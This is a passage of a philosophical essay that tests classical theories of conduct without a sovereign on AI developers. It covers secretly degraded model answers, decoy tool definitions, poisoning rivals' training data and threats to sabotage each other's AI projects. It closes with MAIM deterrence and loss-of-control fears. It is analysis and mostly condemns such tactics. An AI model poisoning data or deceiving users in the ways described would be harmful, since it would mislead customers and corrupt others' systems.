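The conflict comes from self-defence. If a state may defend itself, and perhaps strike first at a rival that is preparing to attack, it needs to know whether the rival is doing so. It can't promise to spy only when it is under threat, because it spies to find out whether it is under threat. The paper also distinguishes between deceiving an enemy to protect people and deceiving him to learn his secrets. In the Second World War, the Allies used a double agent to feed Germany false information so that it would shorten the range of its rockets, which spared part of London. According to the paper, Kant's ethics should allow this, but not a spy who tricks his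 way into an enemy commander's household.

Their factual objection is that spying sometimes creates trust. A state may be unwilling to sign an arms agreement if it cannot tell whether the other side will cheat, and intelligence can give it the confidence to sign. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's means of monitoring. Their other main example is George Blake, a British intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Soviet Union. In 1955 he told the Soviets that Britain was preparing to tap telephone lines in Soviet-controlled parts of Berlin. They argue that the taps reassured the British that no attack was coming, and that knowing about the taps reassured the Soviets.

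These examples weaken Kant's claim that spying inevitably destroys trust, but not equally. Monitoring that both sides have accepted in a treaty can be announced to everyone and still work, so it passes the publicity test and looks more like inspection than treachery. The Blake case did involve treachery, but its good effect was largely accidental, because the British did not know that the other side was aware of their eavesdropping. The case shows that spying can calm a rivalry but provides little evidence of how often it does.

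The paper argues that Kant was wrong to group spying with assassination and disinformation, because only spying can produce reliable information that helps rivals make peace. It does not defend the other practices, and it describes disinformation as an instrument of aggression. That limit matters for sabotage. A developer that read a rival's safety tests might learn that the rival's project was less reckless than it had feared, but one that altered the results would have no such defence.

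### Applying the arguments to AI developers

Kant never considered commercial rivals, so any verdict on AI developers is an application of his arguments and not something he held.

Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 are a difficult case because the company published the policy but hid each use of it. The policy comes close to passing the publicity test. Anthropic said it would secretly weaken some answers about frontier AI development, and it could still deny customers that help because they couldn't tell which answers it had weakened. The protests that followed do not prove that the policy was unjust. The test is about resistance that anyone could foresee because a plan threatens everyone, and many just policies are unpopular.

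A single weakened answer clearly fails the test, because the seller could not tell the customer that it had made the answer worse on purpose and still expect the customer to rely on it. So the result depends on whether we test the policy or the individual answer.

The answer seems the better choice. Ticket inspectors don't say which train they will board, but passengers still get the journey they paid for, whereas a customer given a secretly weakened answer doesn't get what they paid for. Anthropic could fairly reply that customers who had read the system card knew the risk and could have gone elsewhere, but many others had no warning.

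The accusations of sabotage that followed in November also give some support to Kant's claim that treachery outlasts the conflict, but they could have other causes, including the limits that Anthropic had placed on Fable 5.2. Those later limits easily pass the publicity test because Anthropic announced them. Passing the test does not make them just, since a leading developer may be able to announce unwelcome terms simply because its customers have nowhere better to go.

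Poisoning a rival's training data is much easier to judge. If a developer announced a policy of planting faults in its competitors' datasets, they would check their data, cut off contact and perhaps do the same in return. The policy works only if they don't know about it. The sixth article's prohibition also fits this case well, because developers who discovered such an attack would have less reason to trust shared datasets or one another's accounts of an accident. They might still be checking everything years after the contest ended.

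Suppose the victim poisons the first developer's data in return. By the reasoning of §42, the first developer has no grounds for complaint. But other people may use the same data, and they have done nothing to forfeit protection. The retaliation also makes the two less likely to agree to stop.

The fake tool definitions in Claude Code are a milder case. Anthropic did not announce them, but it could have said that copied sessions contain false tools. That would have given away part of the trick while also discouraging copying, which was presumably the aim. The decoys therefore probably pass the publicity test, although a strict Kantian would have some reason under §57 to object to them as false reports.

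An open threat is a harder case for Kant. Suppose a developer with a commanding lead declares that it will wreck the project of any rival that comes close. The negative test cannot rule this out, and the threat seems to pass the positive version because it has to be public to work. The same difficulty arises for MAIM, in which states would announce their threats in advance.

The purpose of the positive version suggests an answer. Publicity is supposed to remove distrust by showing people a policy they can accept, while a threat works by frightening them. But Kant has stronger arguments against the threat elsewhere. In §46 he says that someone who decides for another person can always wrong that person, which cannot happen when everybody decides together about everybody. The leader in this example makes a rule for its rivals that it does not apply to itself.

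In §60 of the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant describes an unjust enemy as one whose publicly expressed will, in words or deeds, reveals a maxim that would make peace impossible if everyone adopted it. If every developer threatened to wreck any project that might overtake its own, they could never leave the state of nature. By this argument, a leading developer could not excuse such a threat by making it openly, because the announcement is what reveals the maxim. Kant says a state may not use every means even against an unjust enemy, so the threatened rivals could resist, but not by treachery.

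### Why companies are not small states

The comparison between companies and states is imperfect, and most of the differences make sabotage harder for a company to justify.

The largest difference from Kant's case is that companies already live under states. Two American developers share courts, so neither can use the argument in §42 that it owes no restraint without assurance. Kant says that people who share a civil condition may treat as enemies only those who have actively harmed them, because the authorities protect everyone. A developer might object that courts provide no assurance against sabotage they cannot detect. This objection has some force, since assurance is supposed to make people safe in practice. But Kant's account of the state of nature depends on the lack of a judge with authority, and these companies have one. Poor evidence is a reason to improve detection and the law,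 but it doesn't return the companies to a condition where each may do what it thinks right.

An American and a Chinese developer are closer to the state of nature, but each still has a government that can negotiate with the other government and punish offenders at home.

Companies hold no public authority, so they lack the powers that Ripstein derives from the defects of the state of nature, and §56 gives the right of prevention to states. A company that attacked a rival for becoming dangerously strong would be claiming a power that Kant disputed even for governments. His bans on treachery aren't limited to states, since the surrender example in §42 illustrates a wrong that any people living without a shared law can commit.

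The argument in §57 applies less well to companies. Employees are not a company's citizens, and they can resign. An order to poison a rival's data may make them worse citizens of their country and less reliable colleagues, but their employer has no place among states to lose. If a government ran the project or ordered the sabotage, the argument would apply in full.

Companies may also fail without anyone having done wrong. Kant argues in his second preliminary article that no state may acquire another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift, because a state is a society of people and not a possession, but investors buy and sell companies every day. When a state disappears, its people may lose the public law that protected their rights, whereas the staff of a bankrupt AI company still have courts, a vote and usually other employers. A developer therefore does not wrong its rivals by driving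 them out of business with a better model, and it cannot defend sabotage as a matter of survival, as a state might.

The same difference weakens the argument from peace. A war must end in either an agreement or destruction, but companies can compete indefinitely, and nobody wants them to settle their competition by treaty. They need trust for more limited purposes, such as warning one another about attacks or believing a rival that says a break-in was an accident. Sabotage would damage that trust, but the consequences would usually fall well short of a war of extermination. For companies, then, the sixth article supports a strong rule against treachery better than it supports Kant's absolute one.

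The duty to leave a lawless condition also applies to companies, but in a modest form. They cannot found a state or a federation, but they can ask legislatures to fill gaps in the law, accept an arbitrator's decision in cross-border disputes, and let outsiders examine their systems. A developer that complained about lawless rivals while opposing any rule that would also bind itself would be choosing to remain in a lawless condition.

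## Do other theories of rules without a ruler demand the same restraint?

Kant's bans on treachery depend on his view of freedom and right, which many people reject. Other writers have asked how parties should treat one another when nobody can enforce the rules, and some assumed only self-interest. These writers disagree about why anyone should keep such rules and whether the rules still apply when others break them. Most sabotage depends on secrecy, so it also matters whether a theory forbids harm that nobody will discover.

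### Self-preservation and the Fool

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), comes closest to permitting sabotage. He argues that people are roughly equal in strength, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or with others' help. Without a common power over them, nobody is safe, so the most reasonable protection is to strike first, by force or trickery, until no one else is strong enough to be a threat. Where there is no such power, he says, nothing is unjust, and force and fraud are "the two cardinal virtues".

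Hobbes wants everyone to leave that condition. His laws of nature are rules for staying alive that people can discover by reason. The first is to seek peace as long as there is hope of it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. The second is to give up the right to do whatever one likes, as long as others do the same. The third is to keep covenants, which are agreements where at least one side has to trust the other to do its part later.

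In chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes says that the laws of nature always bind *in foro interno*, or in conscience, so we must sincerely want people to follow them. They bind *in foro externo*, or in conduct, only where following them is safe. Someone who kept all his promises when nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others". But someone who breaks these laws despite good security that others will keep them is seeking war. A developer in a lawless condition could therefore break these laws to protect itself, but it would have to stop once its rivals gave it enough assurance that they would keep them.

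Hobbes's Fool asks why he should keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit him, especially if the prize would put him beyond the power of others. Hobbes limits his reply to cases where the other party has already done its part or some power can make both sides perform. He first says that a reckless act doesn't become reasonable because it happens to turn out well. He then argues that nobody can survive a state of war without allies. If a man shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies, they will accept or keep him only by mistake, and he can't count on that.

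This reply applies well to silent degradation, because a customer who has paid for a service has already done their part. But it doesn't cover a developer that poisons the data of a rival it has promised nothing, because that developer breaks no covenant. Hobbes would not call the poisoning unjust in a state of nature, although it could still violate the duty to seek peace. Two American developers can't use this excuse, because they share a government.

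The Fool can reply that he is relying on a low chance of discovery, which he can estimate, and not on his allies' foolishness. If that chance is 2%, the harm from losing his allies must be at least 50 times his gain to deter him. Hobbes assumed that an outcast would die, which is easily enough harm. A company that lost its partners and customers might not lose that much.

Hobbes thought that states always lived in this condition. He described kings as standing like gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another, and keeping "continual spies upon their neighbours". He found this less miserable than anarchy among individuals, because each king still protected his subjects' work. States therefore have less reason than individuals to submit to a common power, and his theory gives them little reason to stop spying.

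### What enemies still owe each other

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius thought that much more of morality still applies in war. In *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), he calls an act unjust if it is incompatible with society among rational beings. His example, from Cicero, is depriving someone of what belongs to him merely for one's own advantage, because society could not last if everyone did this.

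Grotius still allows a good deal of deception. In the chapter *What is Lawful in War*, he permits an army to pretend to flee or to wear the enemy's uniform. Each army chooses its own uniform, so nobody has agreed that it must mean anything. But people who use words tacitly agree to use them in their ordinary sense, so a lie violates the listener's right to judge freely. Grotius thinks public enemies can lose this protection against false statements but not against false promises, because a promise gives the other side a right to have it kept. Even a request for talks implies a promise that both sides can attend safely.

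Grotius is even stricter about trade. The parties to a contract must disclose everything necessary to carry it out, and he quotes an old Athenian saying that all dealing in markets should be open. Both the false accounts that Anthropic alleged and its own hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 would fail this standard. Since companies are not at war, they can't claim the freedom to deceive that he gives to armies.

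The fake tool definitions in Claude Code are easier to defend. *What is Lawful in War* holds that a speaker does not wrong a third person who misunderstands words addressed to someone else, even if the speaker hoped he would. Claude Code sends the false definitions to Claude, which can ignore them, so a copier who records the exchange is like an eavesdropper. The excuse is weaker when the definitions mislead honest customers who record their own sessions, because those customers are part of the conversation.

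Grotius also forbids us to persuade others to do what would be wrong for them. An army may not urge an enemy's subject to betray his town, although it may use a deserter who comes of his own accord. By this rule, a developer that bribed a rival's engineer to plant a fault would share the engineer's guilt for betraying his employer, even if it had some right to harm the rival in another way.

Grotius accepts that states may send spies, though an enemy who catches them may punish them severely. He is less tolerant of poison. He thinks that under natural law, killing an enemy with poison is no different from killing him with a sword, but that the better nations have long agreed not to use poison because it is so hard to guard against. He allows an army to make water undrinkable by other means, which he compares to diverting a river. Corrupted training data is more like poison than like undrinkable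 water, because the developer takes it in without noticing, whereas it could see that a rival had blocked its access to the data.

In *On Good Faith Between Enemies*, Grotius says that we must keep faith even with pirates and treacherous enemies, but also that the obligation ends when the other party violates its side of the agreement. These claims are consistent if a bad reputation does not cancel an agreement but a breach of that agreement does. Hobbes similarly says that if a man's fault is enough to release us from our covenant with him, it should have stopped us from making the covenant. A developer that signs a pact with a rival it already distrusts therefore cannot withdraw until the rival breaches the pact.

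For Grotius, deceiving someone can violate their rights even if they never find out, so secrecy is no defence. His theory is weaker as a practical restraint. Liberty Fund's *Grotius and the Laws of War II* recalls that Kant counted him among the "sorry comforters" because states quoted such writers to justify their wars but never gave up a war on their advice.

### Rules that grow from practice

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that rules could restrain people without a sovereign or a prior right. *Of the origin of justice and property* (1740) compares such rules to the understanding between two men rowing a boat, who keep time with each other although neither has promised anything. I leave your possessions alone as long as you leave mine alone, and we both benefit. The rule develops slowly, as people repeatedly experience the trouble that comes from breaking it. They first follow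 it out of self-interest, and later come to disapprove of injustice even when it does not affect them, because they sympathise with those it harms.

On this account, developers could establish a rule against sabotage without signing anything, and their small number would help. Hume observes in *Of the origin of government* that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people can't do this without a government, because each will try to leave the work to the others. The few companies at the frontier of AI are closer to the two neighbours.

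But people learn from experience only what they can observe. If developers caught one another breaking into computers and saw the expense and retaliation that followed, they might settle on a rule against it. Experience is less likely to lead them to a rule against silent degradation, because a victim who blames a poor result on a weak model learns nothing about the harm sabotage does.

Such a rule is also fragile. People prefer a small gain now to a larger one later, and Hume says that seeing others do this gives them a new reason to do the same. Anyone who kept the rules when others did not would be the "cully", or dupe, of his own integrity. In *Of Justice* (1751), Hume imagines a virtuous man who falls among ruffians, far from any law. The man may arm himself with any sword he can seize, no matter who owns it. Similarly, he says, a civilised nation fighting an enemy that observes no rules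 of war must stop observing them where they no longer serve a purpose. Kant's bans on treachery would still apply in that war.

More worryingly, Hume says we would owe no justice to rational creatures too weak ever to make us feel their resentment, though we should treat them gently. A developer with an unbeatable lead might argue that its rivals are in this position. But Hume notes how easily superior strength tempted Europeans to see the American Indians this way, and the developer would still have courts and customers to fear.

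Hume expects less of governments than of individuals. He argues in *Of the laws of nations* that princes have the same basic duties as their subjects to respect possessions and keep promises, but that these duties have less force because states only benefit from dealing with one another, while individuals could not survive without society. He adds in *Of Political Society* that reasons of state may excuse a government from a treaty that would do it considerable harm, but only the most extreme necessity can excuse an individual who breaks a promise or invades another's property. Companies can't use a government's excuse because, like individuals, they depend on society, which protects the contracts and property they need to operate.

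Hume's "sensible knave" is his character most relevant to hidden sabotage. The knave accepts that honesty is usually the best policy and generally keeps the rules, but he breaks them whenever he can profit without doing society much harm. Hume admits that anyone who thinks this reasoning needs an answer would be hard to satisfy. His only reply is that honest people hate treachery and value their peace of mind more than money. He adds that knaves often plan to cheat in moderation, then give in to a large temptation and lose their reputations completely.

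A company has no peace of mind to lose, but its employees do, and an engineer told to write the sabotage code may refuse or tell someone. The warning about temptation also seems sound, since a developer that got away with sabotage once would probably find it easier to try again. Neither point proves that a single, perfectly hidden act of sabotage would be unprofitable.

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, used similar ideas to explain order among states. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), he argued that all societies try to limit violence, make sure people keep their promises, and keep possession of property reasonably stable. States can form a society without a government if they recognise some common interests and consider themselves bound by common rules. They support those rules through diplomacy, international law, a balance of power, the special role of the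 great powers, and sometimes war.

Bull noticed that a state that breaks a rule usually offers an excuse, which suggests that it still accepts the rule. AI developers behave in much the same way. OpenAI denied hiring xAI's staff to obtain secrets and did not defend stealing them. Anthropic apologised for its hidden limits. This is weak evidence of a shared rule, because a company that faces a lawsuit or angry customers has good reason to deny or apologise whether or not it accepts the rule.

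Bull was mainly explaining how order works, and he did not think that order should always come before justice. His account shows why sabotage between states would be damaging once discovered, but it gives no separate reason to avoid sabotage that is never discovered. War could sometimes preserve the society of states by stopping one state from dominating the rest, but this supports sabotage by companies less than it might seem to, because nobody has given companies the job of preventing domination.

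### Does it pay to be trustworthy?

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to give the Fool a better answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He asked which disposition it is rational to have, rather than whether each breach would benefit the person who commits it. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever benefits him most on each occasion. A *constrained maximiser* keeps a fair and mutually beneficial bargain even when breaking it would benefit him more, but only with people he expects to keep it too.

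If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, the constrained maximisers would cooperate with one another and exclude the straightforward maximisers. If nobody could see these dispositions, the straightforward maximisers would exploit the constrained ones. Gauthier thought real people are "translucent", meaning others can judge their disposition imperfectly but better than by guessing.

To work out how well constrained people must judge others, let *r* be the proportion of people who are constrained. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained people recognise each other and cooperate, and let *q* be the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained person and exploits him. In all other meetings nobody cooperates, and each gets *P*. The payoffs *R*, *T*, *P* and *S* mean the same as in the earlier games.

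A constrained person can expect

*P* + *rp*(*R* − *P*) − (1 − *r*)*q*(*P* − *S*),

while a straightforward maximiser can expect

*P* + *rq*(*T* − *P*).

Constraint therefore pays better when

*p*/*q* > (*T* − *P*)/(*R* − *P*) + ((1 − *r*)/*r*) × (*P* − *S*)/(*R* − *P*).

The first term on the right reflects the temptation to cheat, and the second reflects the danger of meeting a cheater. With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments (5, 3, 1 and 0), the condition becomes *p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

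| Share of constrained maximisers, *r* | How many times larger than *q* must *p* be? |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.06 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 6.5 |

Suppose half of all developers are constrained, they recognise one another 60% of the time, and a cheat fools them 20% of the time. A constrained developer can expect 1.5 points from each meeting and a cheat 1.4, so constraint is the better strategy. If cheats fooled them 30% of the time, a constrained developer would get 1.45 and a cheat 1.6. The argument also fails where constrained developers are very rare, because the ratio they need between recognising one another and being fooled grows without limit as their share of all developers, *r*, approaches zero.

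This theory deals with undetected sabotage better than Hobbes did. If others can recognise a developer's character before they deal with it, the developer may benefit from being trustworthy even if nobody could ever trace a particular breach. A constrained maximiser that has made a bargain with a suitable partner will not look for chances to break it secretly, but it owes no such restraint to a rival that it thinks will cheat.

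The obvious objection is that a developer gets these benefits by *seeming* trustworthy. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argued in *Deception and Reasons to Be Moral* (1989) that if a good actor can gain partners' trust and also keep the profits of cheating, the rational choice is to become a good actor. Gauthier could reply that acting is difficult, and that honest people have good reason to get better at spotting actors. But much depends on this reply, because in the figures above, a rise of only 10 percentage points in *q* reverses the result.

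It is hard to say whether a company's real intentions are easier to detect than a person's. A company has many employees who might expose a hidden policy, and its source code could leak, as Claude Code's did. But it can also hire professionals to manage its reputation, and a new chief executive can change its character while its name stays the same.

Another objection is that a disposition can be useful to have and still lead to foolish acts. On this view, a developer that has won its rivals' trust and sees a safe chance to betray them has no reason to keep following a disposition that now costs it money. Gauthier held that if the disposition is rational, so are the acts that follow from it. Derek Parfit and many other philosophers disagreed.

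Gauthier also restricted what people may do before they bargain. Nobody may improve his own position by making someone else's worse, except to avoid becoming worse off himself. This rule condemns most sabotage between developers that have promised each other nothing, a case that Hobbes left open. Gauthier meant it to allow ordinary competition. He thought a perfectly competitive market would need no further moral constraints, as long as it was free of force and fraud.

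### What if everyone did the same?

The economist John Roemer explains cooperation without relying on reputation. In the usual theory, each player chooses what is best for himself given what the others are doing. Roemer's *How We Cooperate* (2019) instead describes a simple Kantian equilibrium, in which each player chooses the single strategy he would most like everyone to follow, including himself.

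The earlier contest between two equal developers shows the difference. When they chose in the usual way, each bought four units of sabotage and ended up worse off. But each could instead ask what amount *s* both should choose. Equal amounts of sabotage cancel out, so each developer would still win half the time whatever the amount. With the same prize and costs, the payoff to each is 50 − 5*s*, which is highest when *s* is zero, so each would want both to choose none.

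This reasoning does not depend on whether anyone would find out, so a developer that followed it would avoid even undetectable sabotage. But Roemer mainly explains how people manage to cooperate, and he does not prove that they must. He expects people to reason this way only when they trust enough of the others to do the same. On this theory, a developer that knew its rival was calculating in the usual way would have no reason to be the only one refraining from sabotage.

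Despite the name, Roemer's approach is quite far from Kant's. Kant asks whether a principle respects everyone's freedom and whether it could be public. Roemer's players consult their own payoffs, so their answer can change when the payoffs do. A developer that was far behind might well prefer that everyone sabotage everyone if it thought this would slow the leader more than itself, but Kant would not accept that a duty could disappear because one side was losing.

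The method can also lead to too much restraint. Two sellers who asked what price they should both charge would choose a high one, as a cartel does. And if honest work only changed who won the prize, both developers would agree to stop working. The calculation leaves out customers, who gain from honest work and lose from sabotage.

### What competition is for

The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath takes customers into account in his market-failures approach, set out in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). He starts from the fact that competition allows people to treat one another in ways that would normally be unkind. A company may try to take all of a rival's customers and need not feel sorry about it. We accept this because competition usually benefits everyone else by lowering prices and improving products.

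Economists have shown that perfectly competitive markets would be efficient, meaning that nobody could become better off without making someone else worse off. This result depends on demanding conditions, including that buyers know what they are getting, no firm is powerful enough to set prices, and companies pay for the harm they cause outsiders. When these conditions fail, a company can make money without producing the benefits that justify competition.

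The law prevents some of this, but it is blunt and expensive to enforce, and legislators can't foresee every trick. Heath concludes that firms shouldn't profit from the market failures that the law doesn't correct. They should compete on price and quality, not exploit their customers' ignorance, and not oppose rules that would correct such failures. A firm that takes advantage of them misses the point of competition, as does a runner who trips an opponent while the referee is looking away.

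Heath's approach separates the cases more clearly than most of the others. A developer may bankrupt its rivals with a better model or attract their engineers with better pay, but it may not corrupt their data, because that makes one product worse without improving another. Secretly giving a customer worse service exploits the customer's ignorance, so it is wrong even if the terms of service permit it and nobody can detect it. Openly refusing to sell is harder to judge, because the customer is informed but a dominant firm might use the refusal to keep newcomers out of the market.

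A rival's misconduct changes little of this. Sabotaging a saboteur leaves customers with two damaged products, so it can hardly restore the benefits of competition. Heath's principles are less helpful to a firm that will go out of business unless it copies some milder abuse that all its competitors practise.

The most serious objection comes from Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), which showed that if one condition for an efficient market fails and nobody can repair it, meeting the remaining conditions may make matters worse. Suppose a monopoly pollutes a river. Breaking up the monopoly would increase competition, but might also increase production and therefore pollution. So a company in a badly flawed market can't assume that it will do good by behaving as it would in a perfect one.

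The market for advanced AI is far from perfect. A few companies dominate it, and the public would suffer most of the harm from a serious accident. If competition is pushing developers to move too fast, sabotage that slows one of them might make everyone safer. Heath can't rule this out by pointing to the benefits of competition, because those benefits are in doubt here.

Still, the objection does not show that any particular act of sabotage would help. A developer would need to know that its rival was dangerous and that sabotage would reduce the danger, and its own interests would bias its judgment on both points. Deceiving customers also adds another market failure. The objection therefore weakens Heath's finer rules about pricing and market power more than it weakens his case against fraud.

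### Where the theories agree and divide

Almost all of these theories forbid a developer from secretly supplying a paying customer with something worse than it agreed to. They differ more sharply on whether a developer may sabotage a rival to whom it has promised nothing, or one that has already cheated.

| Theory | Why keep the rule? | Does it bind when others break it? | Does it forbid undetected sabotage? |
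|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | Treachery makes a lawful peace impossible | Yes, for treachery | Yes |
| Hobbes | Survival requires peace and allies | In conscience only, unless conduct is safe | Only if it breaks a valid covenant, and the argument is weak if discovery is unlikely |
| Grotius | Society among rational beings depends on it | Yes, until the other side breaks the same agreement | Yes between companies, though enemies at war may use ruses |
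| Hume | Mutual advantage, later supported by sympathy | No, once it has become useless | Yes, but he has no proof that would convince a knave |
| Bull | Order among states depends on it | Usually, since a society can survive some breaches | Gives no separate reason against it |
| Gauthier | Trustworthy parties get better partners | Not towards those likely to cheat | Yes, if others can judge character well enough |
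| Roemer | Each prefers that everyone show restraint | Not without trust in the others | Yes, where sabotage only cancels out |
| Heath | Competition should benefit the public | Yes, though less clearly if the firm would fail | Yes |

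## When does pressure on a rival become coercion?

A supplier that openly refuses to sell to a rival deceives nobody, so the arguments against treachery don't apply. The refusal can still do serious harm, and the supplier can use the prospect of that harm to pressure the rival. States could go much further and threaten to wreck each other's AI projects. In either case, whether the pressure is coercive depends on what the rival was already entitled to.

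### Threats, offers and baselines

In his essay *Coercion* (1969), the American philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing what happens if you refuse a proposal with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. A robber who demands your money in return for your life is making a threat, because refusing leaves you worse off than if he had never appeared, while a baker selling bread is making an offer, because refusing leaves you where you were.

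"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Suppose an owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does him a favour. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. When the two differ, Nozick used the one that the person receiving the proposal would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so Nozick counted the proposal as a threat.

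Under Nozick's rule, a dealer who normally sells an addict drugs for money makes a threat if he suddenly demands that the addict beat somebody up instead. The usual sale is the baseline, even though nobody is entitled to illegal drugs. Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) ties the baseline more closely to what people have a right to. Wertheimer also held that a proposal coerces someone only if it leaves them no reasonable alternative.

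Whether a supplier's demand is a threat or an offer depends on what its customer is already entitled to. Suppose a company earns 10 a month with a supplier's model and 4 without it, and the supplier will withhold the model unless the company does a favour that would cost it 3. The company will agree, because 7 is better than 4. The demand is a threat if the company's contract entitles it to the model, because the baseline is then 10 and refusing would leave the company 6 below it. Once the contract has run out, the baseline is 4, so the supplier is making an offer, even if an unwelcome one.

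The philosopher David Zimmerman objected in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) to building moral judgments into the definition in this way. If we have to decide what is wrong before we can call a proposal coercive, we can't use coercion to explain why the proposal is wrong. That is a real drawback, but the definition does direct attention to who was entitled to what, which is what the parties usually disagree about.

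### Three disputes over access

In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a maker of coding tools that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy for $3 billion. Two months later, Wired reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's API access to Claude. OpenAI has also announced plans to cut off a customer that a rival had bought.

The third case involved Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had already absorbed his AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models.

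| | Anthropic and Windsurf | Anthropic and OpenAI | OpenAI and Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated reason** | Limited computing power, and it "would be odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI | OpenAI's staff had used Claude Code in breach of the terms | Musk's companies had broken contracts before |
| **Notice** | Less than five days, according to Windsurf | None reported | 76 days, the most the contract allowed |
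| **Dependence** | High, since many programmers preferred Claude | Low, since OpenAI had its own models | About 5% of user traffic |
| **Reply** | Windsurf was disappointed and had wanted to pay for full capacity | Testing rivals' models is standard, and Anthropic could still use OpenAI's | Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" |

Anthropic's two explanations for cutting off Windsurf's access to Claude could both be true, but later events suggest that ownership mattered more than computing power. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, Cognition bought the company instead, and Windsurf soon regained access to Claude.

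To explain its distrust of SpaceX further, OpenAI alleged that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken its contract with OpenAI. It also pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but they concern other companies Musk owned, and nobody had accused Cursor itself of anything.

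The customers were less dependent on their suppliers than they may appear. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Cursor's users could still have reached OpenAI's models with their own API keys or through cloud services such as Microsoft Azure. Windsurf's users could also use their own keys for Claude. On Wertheimer's view, alternatives like these make coercion less likely even if the supplier behaves badly.

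OpenAI never cut off Cursor. It extended access on 12 November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies and promised stronger protections around the use of its models and their outputs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, although OpenAI had refused in August to supply Cursor with future models. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

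Cursor's contract is a better baseline than its expectations for judging what it was entitled to, because a customer's past purchases and expectations can't by themselves oblige a supplier to keep selling. Cursor had used OpenAI's models for nearly four years, and Truell evidently expected this to continue, but Cursor had agreed to a clause that let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership.

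A supplier that has encouraged other companies to build on its service may still owe them time to adjust. Windsurf therefore has a stronger complaint than Cursor, though its contract with Anthropic is not public. Even Windsurf could not reasonably have expected Anthropic to supply it forever.

### Refusing, punishing and controlling

A supplier may refuse to deal with a customer only because it wants to end the relationship. It may also refuse in order to punish the customer for something the customer has done, or threaten to refuse in order to change what the customer does next. It helps to ask whether the customer could do anything to get the service back, because a threat comes with a way to do so and a plain refusal may not.

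Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude from Windsurf looks like a refusal to deal, since Anthropic made no public demand of Windsurf. It would have been an attempt at control if Anthropic had told Windsurf in advance that it would lose Claude if it sold itself to OpenAI. Other start-ups may have concluded anyway that they would lose Claude if they did the same, and a supplier can benefit from that belief without giving a warning.

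Anthropic may have withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude partly as punishment, since it was responding to an alleged breach of its terms. But it told Wired that OpenAI could keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A supplier that wanted only to hurt OpenAI would have had little reason to allow that.

OpenAI initially refused Cursor, then reached a deal. Its August announcement contained no demand, but three months later SpaceX had accepted stronger protections. OpenAI may have wanted those terms from the start, or it may have changed its mind for other reasons. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI never explained the reversal, and repeats TechCrunch's guess that the company wanted more revenue before its share offering. Even if OpenAI had planned this, it would have been using a contractual right to get better protection against misuse of its models. That is hard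 bargaining, but it doesn't involve a threat to leave Cursor worse off than it was entitled to be.

The same right would be harder to defend if it were used to win an unrelated concession. Suppose OpenAI had demanded that SpaceX drop a lawsuit or stop hiring OpenAI's engineers in return for continued access. Blackmail raises the same problem. It may be lawful to reveal a man's affair and lawful to ask him for money, but it is a crime to ask for money in return for silence. A right to withdraw a service therefore doesn't automatically include a right to threaten withdrawal for every purpose. Much seems to depend on how closely the demand relates to the reason for having the right. A supplier worried about copying, for example, can fairly ask for safeguards against it.

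Pressure through third parties is even more suspect. If Apple did threaten suppliers to stop them from working with OpenAI, as OpenAI alleges, it was trying to control a relationship it wasn't part of.

As retaliation, though, withdrawing access has some advantages over sabotage. The victim knows who did it and why, the supplier can reverse it, and no customer unknowingly relies on damaged work. But it works only while the customer needs the service more than the supplier needs the money. After the purchase, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised that the company would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Clubic repeats a claim that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres. If that is right, cutting off Cursor would have been much riskier for Anthropic than cutting off Windsurf.

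### How mutual sabotage between states is meant to work

Governments can make threats that no supplier can. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the United States, China and other powers can already wreck one another's most dangerous AI projects and will do so if they feel threatened enough. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

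The argument begins with a state watching a rival approach superintelligence. If the rival loses control of its system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to invent weapons that nobody else can resist, perhaps including some that neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. A state that believes both claims sees a threat to its survival either way, so it will act before the project is finished. It should most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help, because a small lead could then quickly become impossible to overcome.

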